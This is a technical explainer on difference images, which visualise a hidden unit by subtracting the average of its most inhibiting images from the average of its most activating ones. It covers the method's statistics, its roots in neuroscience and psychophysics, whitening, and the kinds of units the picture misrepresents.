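# Visualising hidden units by subtracting the average inhibiting image from the average activating image

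## How the picture is made and where the idea comes from

A difference image is a picture of what one hidden unit in an image classifier responds to. To make one, an analyst runs images through the trained network, separately averages the images that give the unit its highest values and those that give it its lowest, and subtracts the low average from the high average, pixel by pixel. The analyst must be able to read the unit's value for each image, but doesn't need gradients or access to the network's weights. Neurophysiologists and psychophysicists have used similar averaging methods since the 1960s to find out what a nerve cell or a human observer responds to. Most of the published evidence is about those related methods, not this exact one.

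### Classifiers, units and weights

An image classifier takes an image's pixels as input and returns a label. Much of the work on small classifiers uses two public datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, birds and cars. The MNIST digits are all centred and about the same size, while the objects in CIFAR-10 vary widely in position, pose and background, which matters a good deal for any method that averages pixels.

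A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The sum before that function is the unit's pre-activation, and the function's output is its activation. Hidden units lie between the pixels and the output labels. A very common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a toy layer with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and no bias. A unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has a pre-activation of 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is also its activation. A unit with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a pre-activation of −3.018 for the same inputs, so its activation is zero.

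In a convolutional network, a filter is a small set of weights that slides across the image and produces a map of values. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the entire filter a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in the map. The method needs one number per image, so applying it to a whole filter requires first reducing the map to one number, for instance by taking its maximum. It should then average the patches around that maximum instead of the full images, because the pattern may appear anywhere in an image.

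A unit in the first hidden layer of an ordinary, non-convolutional network has one weight for every pixel. For MNIST that makes 784 weights, which can be arranged as a 28-by-28 image. The scikit-learn example *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* does this for a network with 40 hidden units that labels 95.3% of its test digits correctly. The picture has a precise meaning because the unit's pre-activation, apart from the bias, is the dot product of the weights and the image (each pixel times its weight, summed). According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the output is therefore larger when the input looks like the weight image, provided the inputs have similar magnitudes, since increasing the contrast also raises the dot product.

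*Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) defines the visualisation of a unit as the input of length one that activates it most. For a first-layer unit, that input is the weight vector rescaled to length one. *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* (2012) relies on the same fact for networks that remove noise from photographs. Although this definition is precise, the resulting images can be hard to interpret. In a small digit classifier with 13,002 weights and biases, the mathematics educators at 3Blue1Brown expected the first-layer weight images to show edges, but found that they looked almost random, with a few loose patterns.

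Deeper units have no weights on pixels. Their weights attach to the activations of other hidden units, so a second-layer unit above those 40 would have 40 weights in no spatial order. *Visualizing Weights*, an article in the online journal Distill, points out that a reader can't interpret such weights without knowing what the connected units respond to. *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment* takes a shortcut by multiplying the weights along every path from a pixel to the deeper unit and adding up the products. That sum would be exact if the units in between passed on their weighted sums unaltered. With ReLU, however, a first-layer unit at zero contributes nothing, so the paths that carry signal change from image to image, and no single weight picture is right for all of them. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) gives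 this as the reason feature visualisation had mostly stopped at the first layer.

The difference image avoids the problem because it is computed using only the input images and the unit's activations, so it works the same way at any depth.

### The recipe

1. Take a trained network, leave its weights fixed, and choose a unit and a set of images. Scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's pre-activation.
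3. Rank the images by that number.
4. Take the nA images at the top as the activating set and the nI images at the bottom as the inhibiting set.
5. Average each set pixel by pixel, which gives two blurred images, mA and mI.
6. Subtract: D = mA − mI.
7. Display D with a colour scale that has zero at its centre and extends equally far in both directions, for example from blue through white to red.

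On this scale, a red pixel is brighter on average in the activating images, and a blue pixel is brighter on average in the inhibiting images. If a pixel averages 0.7 in the activating set and 0.2 in the inhibiting set, D is +0.5 there. On MNIST, where the strokes are bright on a dark background, this means that ink at that pixel is associated with a high value of the unit. White is the easiest colour to misread because it can arise in different ways. The corners of an MNIST difference image are white because no digit ever reaches them, but a pixel in the middle may be white because ink falls there equally often in both sets, and the unit may still depend on that pixel in combination with others. The colours do not show weights, since a pixel can be red merely because it tends to be bright together with another pixel that affects the unit.

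If the scale is stretched to fit each picture's own range of values, a faint, meaningless pattern looks as bold as a strong one, so pictures meant for comparison should share one scale, as the weight images in the scikit-learn example do. A colour image has three values per pixel, so its difference image consists of three pictures, one each for red, green and blue. An analyst can show them separately, or add mid-grey to D and view the result as an ordinary colour image, where grey means no difference.

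*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists several problems with using individual dataset images to understand a unit. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. It is also hard to distil one description from the large set of images that a unit may respond to. Averaging is a crude answer to both problems, because it blurs out whatever varies among the images and keeps what stays in place. However, it also blurs out a feature that changes position, even if the unit responds to it every time.

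The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of images share. The average of almost any hundred MNIST digits is a bright smudge in the middle of the frame, so an average of the activating images alone is mostly that smudge.

### Choices within the recipe

A small set contains only the images that activate or inhibit the unit most strongly, but its average is noisy. A larger set gives a smoother average but includes images that barely affect the unit. Nguyen and colleagues describe inspecting a unit's top nine images as common practice, and warn that the nine may reflect only one of several kinds of feature that activate the unit. Nine is a sensible number to inspect individually but far too few to average.

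An analyst can fix the size of the activating and inhibiting sets as a percentage of the images or set it with a threshold on the unit's value. With a percentage, every unit gets the same number of images and its picture has a comparable margin of error. Network dissection, a method that matches filters to labelled regions of images, also cuts at the top 1%, according to Feucht and Bau. The top 1% of the MNIST training set is 600 images, so if a ReLU unit is active for only 200 of the 60,000 images, two thirds of its activating set consists of images that do not activate it. A threshold avoids this problem but leaves some units with a handful of images and others with thousands. It is easy to report nA and nI next to each picture so that readers can see how many images went into each average.

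The recipe gives every image in a set the same weight. The main alternative weights each image by the unit's activation. Its full form, the activation-weighted average, uses every image without dividing them into two sets. Weighting keeps information that a cut-off discards, but a few extreme images can dominate the result. With weights w, the average is only as stable as a plain average of (Σw)²/Σw² images. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, used a related method, averaging random noise images according to the digit that a classifier assigned to them. Weighting the images by the classifier's confidence, or keeping only the confident cases, did not change the averages significantly. Because that comparison used noise images and the whole network's answers, it is weak evidence that the same holds for hidden units and photographs.

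Training images outnumber test images, by six to one in MNIST, but the network has already been fitted to them. The scikit-learn network scores 98.6% on its training images and 95.3% on the rest, so it behaves measurably differently on the two sets. The sensible course is to make one picture from each set and distrust whatever appears in only one. Neither picture can show a response to something the dataset lacks.

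### Ties at zero

ReLU causes a problem in the third step. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is negative for 40,000 of the 60,000 training images. Its activation is then exactly zero for all 40,000, so they tie for the lowest activation. A sorting routine will typically pick the hundred that come first or last in the file. If the file groups the digits by class, the inhibiting average may be a clear picture of a 0 that has nothing to do with the unit.

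Ranking images by pre-activation removes the ties that ReLU creates when it turns different negative values, such as −3.018 and −0.01, into zero. For functions that always rise, such as the sigmoid or tanh, pre-activation and activation put the images in the same order, so the choice between them hardly matters. Software that reports only each layer's output needs a small change to expose the pre-activation.

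A fair objection to this remedy is that the rest of the network receives only the activation, so the difference between −3.018 and −0.01 has no effect downstream. A picture based on that difference describes the unit's weighted sum more than its role in the network. Someone who cares mainly about that role can put all the silent images into the inhibiting set, though choosing an arbitrary hundred of the 40,000 cannot be justified. Using all of them is legitimate, but it produces a different picture, which contrasts the activating images with a broad background instead of with the images that oppose them most.

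The extreme case is a dead unit, whose activation is zero for every image. Borji and Lin found dead filters when they analysed a CIFAR-10 network with ReLU, and switched its convolutional layers to tanh. Using pre-activations instead would produce a picture for a dead unit without changing the network, but the picture would show something that never affects the output.

### How much of the picture is chance

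Each pixel of D is a difference between two sample means, so it has an ordinary sampling error. If the pixel's brightness has standard deviation s within each set, the mean of n images has variance s²/n, and the variances of two separate means add. The standard error of the difference is therefore

s × √(1/nA + 1/nI).

With s = 0.3 and 100 images in each set, the standard error is 0.3 × √0.02, or about 0.04. A difference of 0.03 at some pixel is then no evidence of a real difference, while one of 0.2 is nearly five standard errors from zero. With nine images in each set the error is 0.14, which would obscure most of the picture, and with 600 it falls to 0.017. Enlarging only one set soon stops helping, since 100 activating images and 10,000 inhibiting ones still leave an error of 0.03.

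An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if all of them varied, some 35 to 40 would pass two standard errors by chance alone. Neighbouring pixels in real images also tend to be bright or dark together, so these pixels form clumps that can look very much like pen strokes. An old remedy is to smooth the picture and show only the pixels significantly different from zero against a grey background. Albert Ahumada, a vision scientist at NASA, printed such a copy beside a picture of this general kind, as he recounts in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001).

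The value of s varies by pixel and by set. It is zero in the empty corners of MNIST images and largest at pixels that strokes cover in some images but not others, and it may be much smaller in an activating set made up almost entirely of images of the digit 1 than in the whole dataset. It is therefore better to compute s for each pixel and each set, and to use √(sA²/nA + sI²/nI). This formula accounts only for sampling error. A small value does not rule out a picture that is stable but misleading, and using more images will not correct such a picture.

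### Ancestry in neurophysiology and psychophysics

The oldest relative of this method is the spike-triggered average. An experimenter shows a nerve cell a stream of random stimuli, notes when the cell fires, and averages the stimuli that came just before the spikes. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, trace the technique to work on hearing by de Boer and Kuyper in 1968. They explain that this averaging amounts to correlating the stimulus with the response. To compute a correlation, one multiplies the two at every moment and adds up the products. Because a spike train is a string of zeros and ones, the moments without a spike drop out, leaving only a sum of the stimuli that preceded spikes. In 1975 Erich Sutter computed this sum on photographic film. He recorded a moving dot on one tape and the responses of a cell in a cat's visual cortex on another, then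 played them back with a short delay between them and let each spike trigger the camera. The film added up the exposures, producing a map of the regions to which the cell responded.

The spike-triggered average already involves a subtraction, though it often goes unnoticed. *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, a 2006 methods article by Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, illustrates it as the mean of the stimuli that elicited spikes minus the mean of all stimuli. People leave out the second mean when the stimuli are noise that averages to zero, but it has to stay for real images, which do not average to zero.

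Subtracting the mean of all images and subtracting the mean of the inhibiting set are closely related. Suppose the activating set is a fraction f of the dataset and the inhibiting set is everything else. Then the overall mean is f·mA + (1 − f)·mI, and

mA − mall = (1 − f) × (mA − mI),

which is the same picture, slightly fainter. The two part company only when the recipe leaves out the middle of the ranking, as it usually does. The inhibiting set then holds the images that push the unit down hardest, and the picture shows a contrast between two extremes.

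The closest precedent for that contrast is in psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, where the subject is a person who gives one of two answers. Ahumada dates the idea to 1965, when two professors advised a graduate student to tape-record the noise in a tone-detection experiment and sort the recordings by what was played and what the listener answered. The first attempt failed because the tones were too faint to find in the digitised tapes. The first visual version came in 1996. In each of 1,600 trials, Ahumada judged whether two line segments, half hidden in random pixel noise, were level or offset by one pixel. Averaging the noise for each combination of stimulus and answer, then subtracting the averages for one answer from those for the other, gave a classification image, which is a map of the pixels that influenced the judgement. *Using auditory classification images for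 the identification of fine acoustic cues* (Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2013) describes the calculation as the average of all noise fields that drew one response minus the average of those that drew the other. The difference image is the same calculation with high and low activation in place of the two responses and real images in place of the noise.

The method adds one average and subtracts the other because the noise averages to zero over all trials with the same stimulus, so any excess in the noises behind one answer must be matched by a deficit in those behind the other. Ahumada used averages rather than plain sums because the images from error trials, which were rarer, looked clearer, and called this "an arbitrary decision". The 2001 analysis justified it for an idealised observer who adds up pixels linearly in white noise.

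The method is slow with human observers. In the experiment by Varnet and colleagues, each of the three listeners judged 10,000 noisy syllables, which took about three hours spread over up to a week. By contrast, Borji and Lin put a million small noise images through a large classifier in about two minutes. They applied both the classification image and the spike-triggered average to neural networks, using the latter on single units, though with noise as the input. *Learning Mid-Level Auditory Codes from Natural Sound Statistics* (2017) similarly averages the natural sounds that strongly activate a model unit, but without subtraction. That average differed strongly from the pattern built into the unit, because neighbouring parts of natural sounds vary together.

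The exact method takes the real images that rank highest and lowest for a hidden unit, and subtracts the average of the lowest from the average of the highest. No known paper introduced it, and it cannot safely be credited to anyone. Its components were standard in two neighbouring sciences before image classifiers became common, and several people may well have combined them independently without thinking the result worth publishing.

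## What the picture measures and which units it misrepresents

A weight is how much a unit's pre-activation changes when one pixel brightens by one and all the others stay fixed. In real images, pixels usually change together. For example, a pen stroke covers a whole row of pixels, and a cloud darkens an entire photograph. A difference image therefore mixes the effect of each pixel with the effects of the pixels that vary with it. If the unit just adds up weighted pixels and the images have a simple enough distribution, a short calculation gives the exact mixture.

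### The formula for a single weighted sum

Suppose the images are Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of their pixels follows a bell curve. The mean image and the pixel covariance matrix S then fully describe their distribution. S has one row and one column for each pixel, so for MNIST it is 784 by 784. Its diagonal holds the variance of each pixel, and every other entry holds the covariance of a pair of pixels, which is positive if the two tend to be bright together.

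Let the unit's pre-activation be z = w·x + b, with mean z̄ and variance σ². To get the covariance between z and one pixel, multiply each weight by the covariance between its own pixel and that one, and add up the products. Doing this for every pixel gives the matrix product Sw, which has one value per pixel and so forms an image itself. When the images are Gaussian, the average of all images that share a particular value of z is

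mall + Sw × (z − z̄)/σ².

As z rises, the average image thus moves along a straight line in the direction Sw. Averaging this expression over the activating set and over the inhibiting set, and subtracting, leaves

D = Sw × (z̄A − z̄I)/σ²,

where z̄A and z̄I are the average pre-activations in the two sets. The fraction is one number for the whole picture. The difference image therefore has the shape of Sw, and the choice of cut-off changes only its contrast. With the top and bottom 10%, the two averages lie 1.755σ above and below the mean, so D = 3.51 × Sw/σ. The nonlinear function that follows the sum makes no difference, because the recipe ranks images by pre-activation.

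Equivalently, D at any pixel equals 3.51 times the pixel's standard deviation times its correlation with the unit. A strong colour therefore means that the pixel varies a lot and that its brightness is correlated with the unit's value, for whatever reason.

Sw has the same shape as w only if the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Real images don't meet that condition, but white noise does, which is why experimenters like it.

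### Two correlated pixels

Take two pixels, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.8, and a unit with weights w = (1, −0.5). Brightening the second pixel alone inhibits the unit. But the product is

Sw = (1 − 0.8 × 0.5, 0.8 − 0.5) = (0.6, 0.3),

and both values are positive, so the second pixel comes out red. In these images, whenever the second pixel is one unit brighter than usual, the first is on average 0.8 brighter. The first adds 0.8 to the sum, the second takes away 0.5, and the unit ends up 0.3 higher. The variance of z is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, so σ is about 0.67, and with the top and bottom 10% the difference image is about (3.14, 1.57).

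If the second pixel's weight were −0.8, the picture would not show it at all. Sw would be (0.36, 0), so the second pixel would be white even though its weight is nearly as large in magnitude as the first pixel's.

The weights can be split into a part that adds the pixels and a part that contrasts them: w = 0.25 × (1, 1) + 0.75 × (1, −1). The contrast part is three times as large, so the unit mainly detects contrast. But the two pixels mostly rise and fall together in these images, and S multiplies (1, 1) by 1.8 and (1, −1) by only 0.2. The result is 0.45 × (1, 1) + 0.15 × (1, −1), so the sum part is three times as large as the contrast part in the picture.

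The picture can mislead anyone who treats it as a template for what activates the unit. When each image is scored by its match with the picture, (3.14, 1.57), the scores correlate at 0.78 with the unit's real values. The brightness of the first pixel alone correlates at 0.89, so it is a better guide to the unit's values than the whole picture.

Whitening undoes the mixing by multiplying D by the inverse of S, which gives about (5.23, −2.62), or (1, −0.5) again apart from scale. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, simulated almost the same case for a model nerve cell. The cell weighted two successive light levels by 0.3 and −0.15, the same ratio, and passed on only positive sums, like a ReLU unit. With white noise as input, the response-weighted average recovered the weights. With strongly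 correlated Gaussian noise, it tilted towards the direction in which the two levels rise together, and whitening brought it back to the true weights. Their average weights each stimulus by the response, so it is related but not identical to the difference image, but under these conditions both are proportional to Sw.

### Deeper units and average gradients

The formula for D covers units that rank images by one weighted sum of pixels, which includes every unit in the first layer. For deeper units there is a more general result, known to statisticians as Stein's lemma. For Gaussian images and any smooth activation a,

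Cov(x, a) = S × E[∇a].

Here ∇a is the gradient, which lists how fast the activation rises as each pixel brightens, and E[∇a] is the gradient's average over all images. The left side is proportional to the activation-weighted average image minus the mean of all images.

The proof starts from p, the Gaussian probability density of the images. Its gradient is ∇p = −S⁻¹(x − mall)p, which rearranges to (x − mall)p = −S∇p. Multiplying both sides by a and integrating over all images turns the left side into Cov(x, a). On the right, integration by parts moves the gradient from p to a and flips the sign, leaving S times the average of ∇a.

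For a first-layer ReLU unit, the gradient is w when the unit is active and zero otherwise. If 30% of the images activate it, the covariance is 0.3 × Sw, which agrees with the earlier formula. For a deeper unit, the gradient varies between images because different units below it are active. The activation-weighted average then reflects the mean of those gradients multiplied by S, and whitening it would give the mean gradient without access to the network's internals.

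The difference image satisfies a variant of the same identity. Suppose every image in the top tenth has a score of 10, every image in the bottom tenth has a score of −10, and the rest have a score of zero. The covariance between the pixels and this score is mA − mI. The score changes only at the two cut-offs, so for Gaussian images the difference image depends on the unit's gradients at images around its 90th and 10th percentiles, and only indirectly on the images at the very top.

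A simple way to check whether a unit computes one weighted sum of Gaussian pixels is to move the cut-off from 5% to 20%. If it does, only the contrast of the picture changes. If the shape also changes by more than sampling error allows, then either the unit does not compute one weighted sum or the pixels are not Gaussian.

When the recipe leaves out the middle of the ranking, subtracting the overall mean gives a picture of the same shape as subtracting the inhibiting mean only if the average of the omitted images lies on the line through mA and mI. This holds for a unit that computes one weighted sum of Gaussian pixels, but it may not hold for a deep unit that is activated by rings and inhibited by vertical strokes. Subtracting the overall mean from that unit's activating average would mostly show how a ring differs from the average digit, while subtracting the inhibiting mean would add a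 strong blue stroke down the middle.

### Why random weights also give digit-like pictures

Sw is the average over all images of (x − mall) × [w·(x − mall)]. Each image, minus the mean image, is multiplied by a single number. The weights affect only those numbers, so Sw is always a combination of the mean-subtracted images. On MNIST, Sw must be blank in the corners and smooth along the strokes, because the digits are. The same is true of the difference image for a unit at any depth, because it is built by adding and subtracting digits.

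The smoothness can be explained by the images' principal components, the patterns along which the images vary, ordered from most variance to least. Random weights contain all the components in roughly equal amounts, including fine-grained speckle. Multiplying by S multiplies each component by its variance, so the few largest dominate. Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues (2013), in *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli*, describe these components for a standard collection of natural photographs. By far the largest is an overall change in brightness, in which all pixels have the same sign. The components ranked below it look like edge detectors. A unit with random weights on photographs will therefore tend to produce a light or dark wash, perhaps with some soft edges, and many people expect a trained vision network to have learned soft edges. On MNIST the leading components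 are blurred contrasts between digit shapes, such as a ring against an upright bar.

A unit with random weights will still produce a strong picture. Suppose the images have one component with variance 100 and another with variance 1. A unit that weights both equally gives a difference image about ten times as strong as that of a unit that weights only the smaller one. Training may well teach a unit to detect a fine detail that separates a 4 from a 9, and its picture would then be fainter than that of an untrained unit.

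An untrained network is therefore a necessary control. The analyst builds a network with the same layers, leaves its weights at their random starting values, runs the same images through it, and displays the difference images on the same colour scale. If these look as much like digits as the trained network's do, the resemblance is not evidence of learning. The comparison needs more than one random unit, because a single unit's picture may look like a ring or a bar by chance.

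Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, report a similar weakness in other methods of explaining image classifiers, which often produce pictures that resemble the output of simple edge detectors. They also cite a controlled study in which such methods favoured certain image features even when those features were absent during training. They are sceptical that randomising weights can establish that an explanation is correct. Their scepticism applies here because a picture that changes after training must depend on the learned weights, but may still give the second pixel the wrong colour.

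### Weights or patterns

Sw and w can give the same pixel opposite signs, so it is unclear which is the right picture of the unit. This dispute began in brain imaging, before it was applied to hidden units. Researchers there train linear classifiers to distinguish two mental states using many measurement channels, and then want to know which parts of the brain are involved.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, argue that one cannot answer that question from the weights, and they imagine a surgeon who relies on such weights to decide where to cut. In their simplest example, one channel records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1,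 −1). Someone reading those weights would conclude that both channels carry the signal equally, although the second carries none of it. In another example, only the first channel differs between two classes of data. By itself, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 with weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so the second channel gets the larger weight.

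To correct this, they convert the weights, which they call a filter, into what they call an activation pattern. For a single output, the pattern is proportional to Sw, the covariance between each channel and the output. In both examples it is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel only. A channel that improves a prediction only by cancelling a disturbance is called a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that, for a two-feature classifier, the pattern likewise gives a suppressor no importance, while two common measures based on altering the inputs give it some. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports that suppressors also mislead many of the usual methods for explaining machine-learning models.

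By this argument, the difference image is the better picture because it is a pattern, and its disagreement with the weights is a merit. Lighting and weather, which Haufe and colleagues name in the 2024 article, are plausible suppressors in photographs. For example, a unit that measures how bright an object is relative to its surroundings needs negative weights on the surroundings to cancel the lighting. If it cancels the lighting completely, and nothing else makes the surroundings vary, the difference image leaves them white and shows only the object.

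The case for the weights is that someone who studies a hidden unit usually wants to understand the network, whereas in brain imaging the classifier is only a tool for understanding the brain. The negative weights correctly show how the unit will respond if somebody paints over the surroundings in an image editor, while the white area is misleading. Changing the lighting in the scene brightens the object and surroundings together and leaves the unit's activation unchanged. The weights predict both outcomes if one knows which pixels the change affects, but predicting either from the pattern also requires S.

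Weights are also hard to interpret on their own. Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the same weights have different meanings under different data, so no one can interpret them without knowing how the inputs vary together. In a unit with weights (1, −1), for example, the second pixel may cancel a disturbance in the first, or the two pixels may be independent pieces of evidence on opposite sides. Some weights also keep their random starting values. During training, the adjustment to a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel's brightness, so the weight for a corner pixel that is black in every MNIST image doesn't change unless some other rule shrinks it. The weight image then shows speckle where the pixels are always black.

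The vector w is best read as describing how the unit computes its value, and Sw as describing what varies with that value in a particular dataset. A difference image shows what the strongly activating images have in common, compared with the strongly inhibiting ones. A caption that calls it a picture of what the unit detects is misleading. In the first layer, where the weights on pixels are available, there is little reason not to print them alongside the difference image.

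### The price of whitening

Whitening is fragile in practice, though it could bring the picture closer to the computation of deeper units, which have no pixel weights to display. Along a component where the images have variance v, the sampling error of the difference image is about √v × √(1/nA + 1/nI), where nA and nI are the numbers of activating and inhibiting images. Whitening divides by v, which leaves an error of about √(1/nA + 1/nI)/√v, so components along which the images vary least contribute the most noise.

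With 100 images in each set, a component with variance 1 has an error of 0.14 after whitening, and one with variance 0.0001 has an error of 14. In the two-pixel example, the whole whitened signal was only about 5. If two neighbouring pixels are almost always equally bright, very few of the images show how the unit responds when they differ, and whitening amplifies the few accidental differences. Lesica and colleagues note that the largest and smallest variances in natural stimuli can differ by several orders of magnitude, so the directions with the least variance can dominate the estimate. In the extreme case, the always-black corners of MNIST, the variance is zero and S has no inverse.

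One remedy is to drop the components with the smallest variances, for example by keeping only enough components to account for a chosen share of the total variance. Another, ridge regularisation, adds a small constant c to every variance before dividing. With c = 0.01, a component of variance 0.0001 is magnified about 100 times instead of 10,000 times. A very large c leaves the difference image, Sw, unchanged apart from scale, and reducing c towards zero moves the picture towards w, the result of full whitening. *Second Order Dimensionality Reduction Using Minimum and Maximum Mutual Information Models* uses ridge regularisation for model nerve cells and picks the constant that brings the result closest to the known true answer. The true answer isn't known for a real unit, but an analyst can choose the constant that gives the best predictions of the unit's values on held-out images.

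Aljadeff and colleagues show that whitening cannot be exact with a finite sample, however large, because the variances estimated from one part of the data do not exactly match those in another part.

D can also have the wrong shape however many images are averaged, because its shape is guaranteed to be Sw only for Gaussian images or others with the same kind of symmetry. Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, proved that the spike-triggered average recovers the weights of a one-filter cell if the stimuli are equally likely in every direction from their mean. Whitening extends this to stimuli that meet the condition after a stretch. For any other distribution, some response rule makes the average point the wrong way, even with infinite data. Lesica and colleagues fed their two-weight cell independent values from an exponential distribution,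 in which small values are common and large ones rare. The inputs were already uncorrelated, so whitening changed nothing, and the estimate was still wrong. With a series of natural light intensities, whitening improved the estimate but did not fully correct it.

Lesica and colleagues removed the remaining error by giving more weight to stimuli that are rare compared with others of the same overall strength. That requires estimating how probable each stimulus is, which is feasible for two inputs, but they warn that it may work less well as the number of inputs grows. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and its pixels are also far from Gaussian, since most are fully black or nearly fully white.

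For a first-layer unit, the distortion can be avoided by weighting every image by its pre-activation (minus the mean pre-activation) instead of sorting the images into two sets. The result is exactly Sw, because the covariance between the pixels and a weighted sum of them equals Sw for any images, Gaussian or not. Full whitening then gives exactly w if S has an inverse. The distortion therefore comes from splitting the ranked images into sets, or from ReLU. For a deep unit, as Borji and Lin point out, the whitened average is equivalent to ordinary linear regression of the responses on the inputs. It is the best linear approximation to the unit over that dataset, but it may be a poor one if the unit is far from linear.

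### Units whose pictures cancel

For some units, D is zero everywhere. Suppose a unit computes (w·x)², where x is an image's deviation from the mean image, and every x is as likely as −x. The unit has the same value for x and −x, so both fall in the same set and cancel in its average. Both sets therefore average to the mean image, and D is zero. Stein's lemma gives the same result, because the gradient, 2(w·x)w, has opposite signs at x and −x and so averages to zero. Whitening doesn't change this, because it only multiplies D by a matrix.

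A first-layer ReLU unit cannot behave like this, because its output never falls as w·x rises. A second-layer unit can, if it adds the outputs of two first-layer units with opposite weights to get the absolute value of w·x. A network trained to give the same answer to both extremes of some feature must contain at least one such unit, even if it is only the output unit. Complex cells in the visual cortex also behave this way, responding equally to an edge and to the same edge with dark and light swapped. The standard model of a complex cell squares the outputs of two filters and adds them. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, note that the spike-triggered average of this model is zero.

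Partial cancellation is more misleading than exact cancellation, which leaves a blank picture that warns the reader. Suppose a unit responds at full strength to one extreme and at 90% of that strength to the opposite one. For symmetric Gaussian images, the activation-weighted covariance has exactly the same shape as it would for a one-sided unit, at a tenth of the strength. If each picture is stretched to its own colour range, the two look the same. The weaker signal also takes far more images to estimate. Paninski found that the error of the spike-triggered average grows with the square root of the number of pixels and is inversely proportional to the shift in the mean along w. With 784 pixels of white noise and a cell that fires for the top tenth of its inputs, an average of 6,000 stimuli should point about 12 degrees away from the true weights. With a tenth of the shift, it would take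 100 times as many stimuli to reach the same accuracy.

Real images are seldom symmetric. MNIST digits are always white on black, so many two-sided units will leave some trace in the picture. Photographs are closer to symmetric, because dark objects on light backgrounds are about as common as the reverse. A unit that responds to the outline of a dog, for example, will be activated by both white dogs on grass and black dogs on snow.

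A picture can also be blank for reasons other than symmetry. For example, with four-pixel images, a unit could be activated by 1100 and 0011 and inhibited by 1010 and 0101. The unit separates the two pairs, but in each pair every pixel is on once and off once, so both averages are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the difference image is zero. Such a unit can be built with three ReLU units. Two apply ReLU to x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₃ + x₄ − 1, and a third in the next layer adds their activations, which gives 1 for the activating images and 0 for the inhibiting images.

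No single weighted sum of the pixels could separate the two activating images from the two inhibiting ones. Both pairs add up to the same total at each pixel, so any set of weights gives them the same combined score, and at least one inhibiting image must score at least as high as the lower-scoring activating image. The unit detects that the first two pixels agree, and averaging each pixel separately gives no information about relations between pixels.

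The pictures of the units below it are also misleading. The unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 is highest for 1100 and lowest for 0011, so its difference image is (1, 1, −1, −1). The image shows strong inhibition at the third and fourth pixels, but the unit has no connection to them. They are blue only because exactly two pixels are on in each of these four images.

### Features that move or vary

When a feature changes position from image to image, averaging removes its fine detail first. Suppose the position varies with a standard deviation of two pixels. For stripes that repeat every 28 pixels, the full width of an MNIST image, the average keeps 90% of the contrast. For stripes that repeat every eight pixels it keeps 29%, and for stripes that repeat every four pixels it keeps less than 1%. The remaining pattern looks like a broad patch, so a reader may conclude that the unit responds to broad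 patches.

Subtraction does not sharpen this. It may remove even the patch, if the inhibiting images have as much ink in the same region but arranged differently. Variation in colour, size and pose has the same effect, so a unit activated by cars of every colour gets a greyish smear. Borji and Lin remark that even the plain mean images of natural-scene datasets do not show sharp objects, and that nobody should expect averages over such data to look like real photographs.

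Averaging the patches around a convolutional filter's strongest response corrects for differences in position, but not in colour, size or pose. Units in fully connected layers have no map of positions, so their images can't be aligned this way.

### Comparing variances instead of means

When the means of two sets agree, their variances may still differ. Spike-triggered covariance, which neurophysiologists developed for complex cells and others like them, looks for that difference. Transferred to a hidden unit, it takes five steps:

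1. Compute the pixel covariance of the activating set.
2. Subtract the pixel covariance of all images.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. These are patterns, each with a number (its eigenvalue) that says how much the variance along that pattern has changed.
4. Repeat the calculation with randomly chosen sets of the same size, and keep only the patterns whose numbers lie outside the range that chance produces.
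5. Multiply the remaining patterns by the inverse of S to correct for correlated pixels.

For the unit that squares w·x, the 10% of Gaussian images that activate it most lie at both extremes of w·x. Their variance along w is about 4.4 times the normal value, so w stands out clearly. If the variance along a pattern falls instead, large deviations of either sign along that pattern keep images out of the activating set.

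The method also solves the four-pixel puzzle, most neatly if one subtracts the covariance of the inhibiting set in the second step. It finds two patterns: (1, 1, −1, −1), along which only the activating images vary, and (1, −1, 1, −1), along which only the inhibiting images vary. Together they show that the unit's activation is high when the first two pixels agree and low when they differ.

The patterns are harder to read than a difference image. Each has an arbitrary overall sign, so red and blue no longer stand for excitation and inhibition. If several filters feed the unit, the method finds the space they span, but the individual patterns may be mixtures of them. Schwartz and colleagues likewise warn that the spike-triggered average of a cell with several filters is only some combination of those filters.

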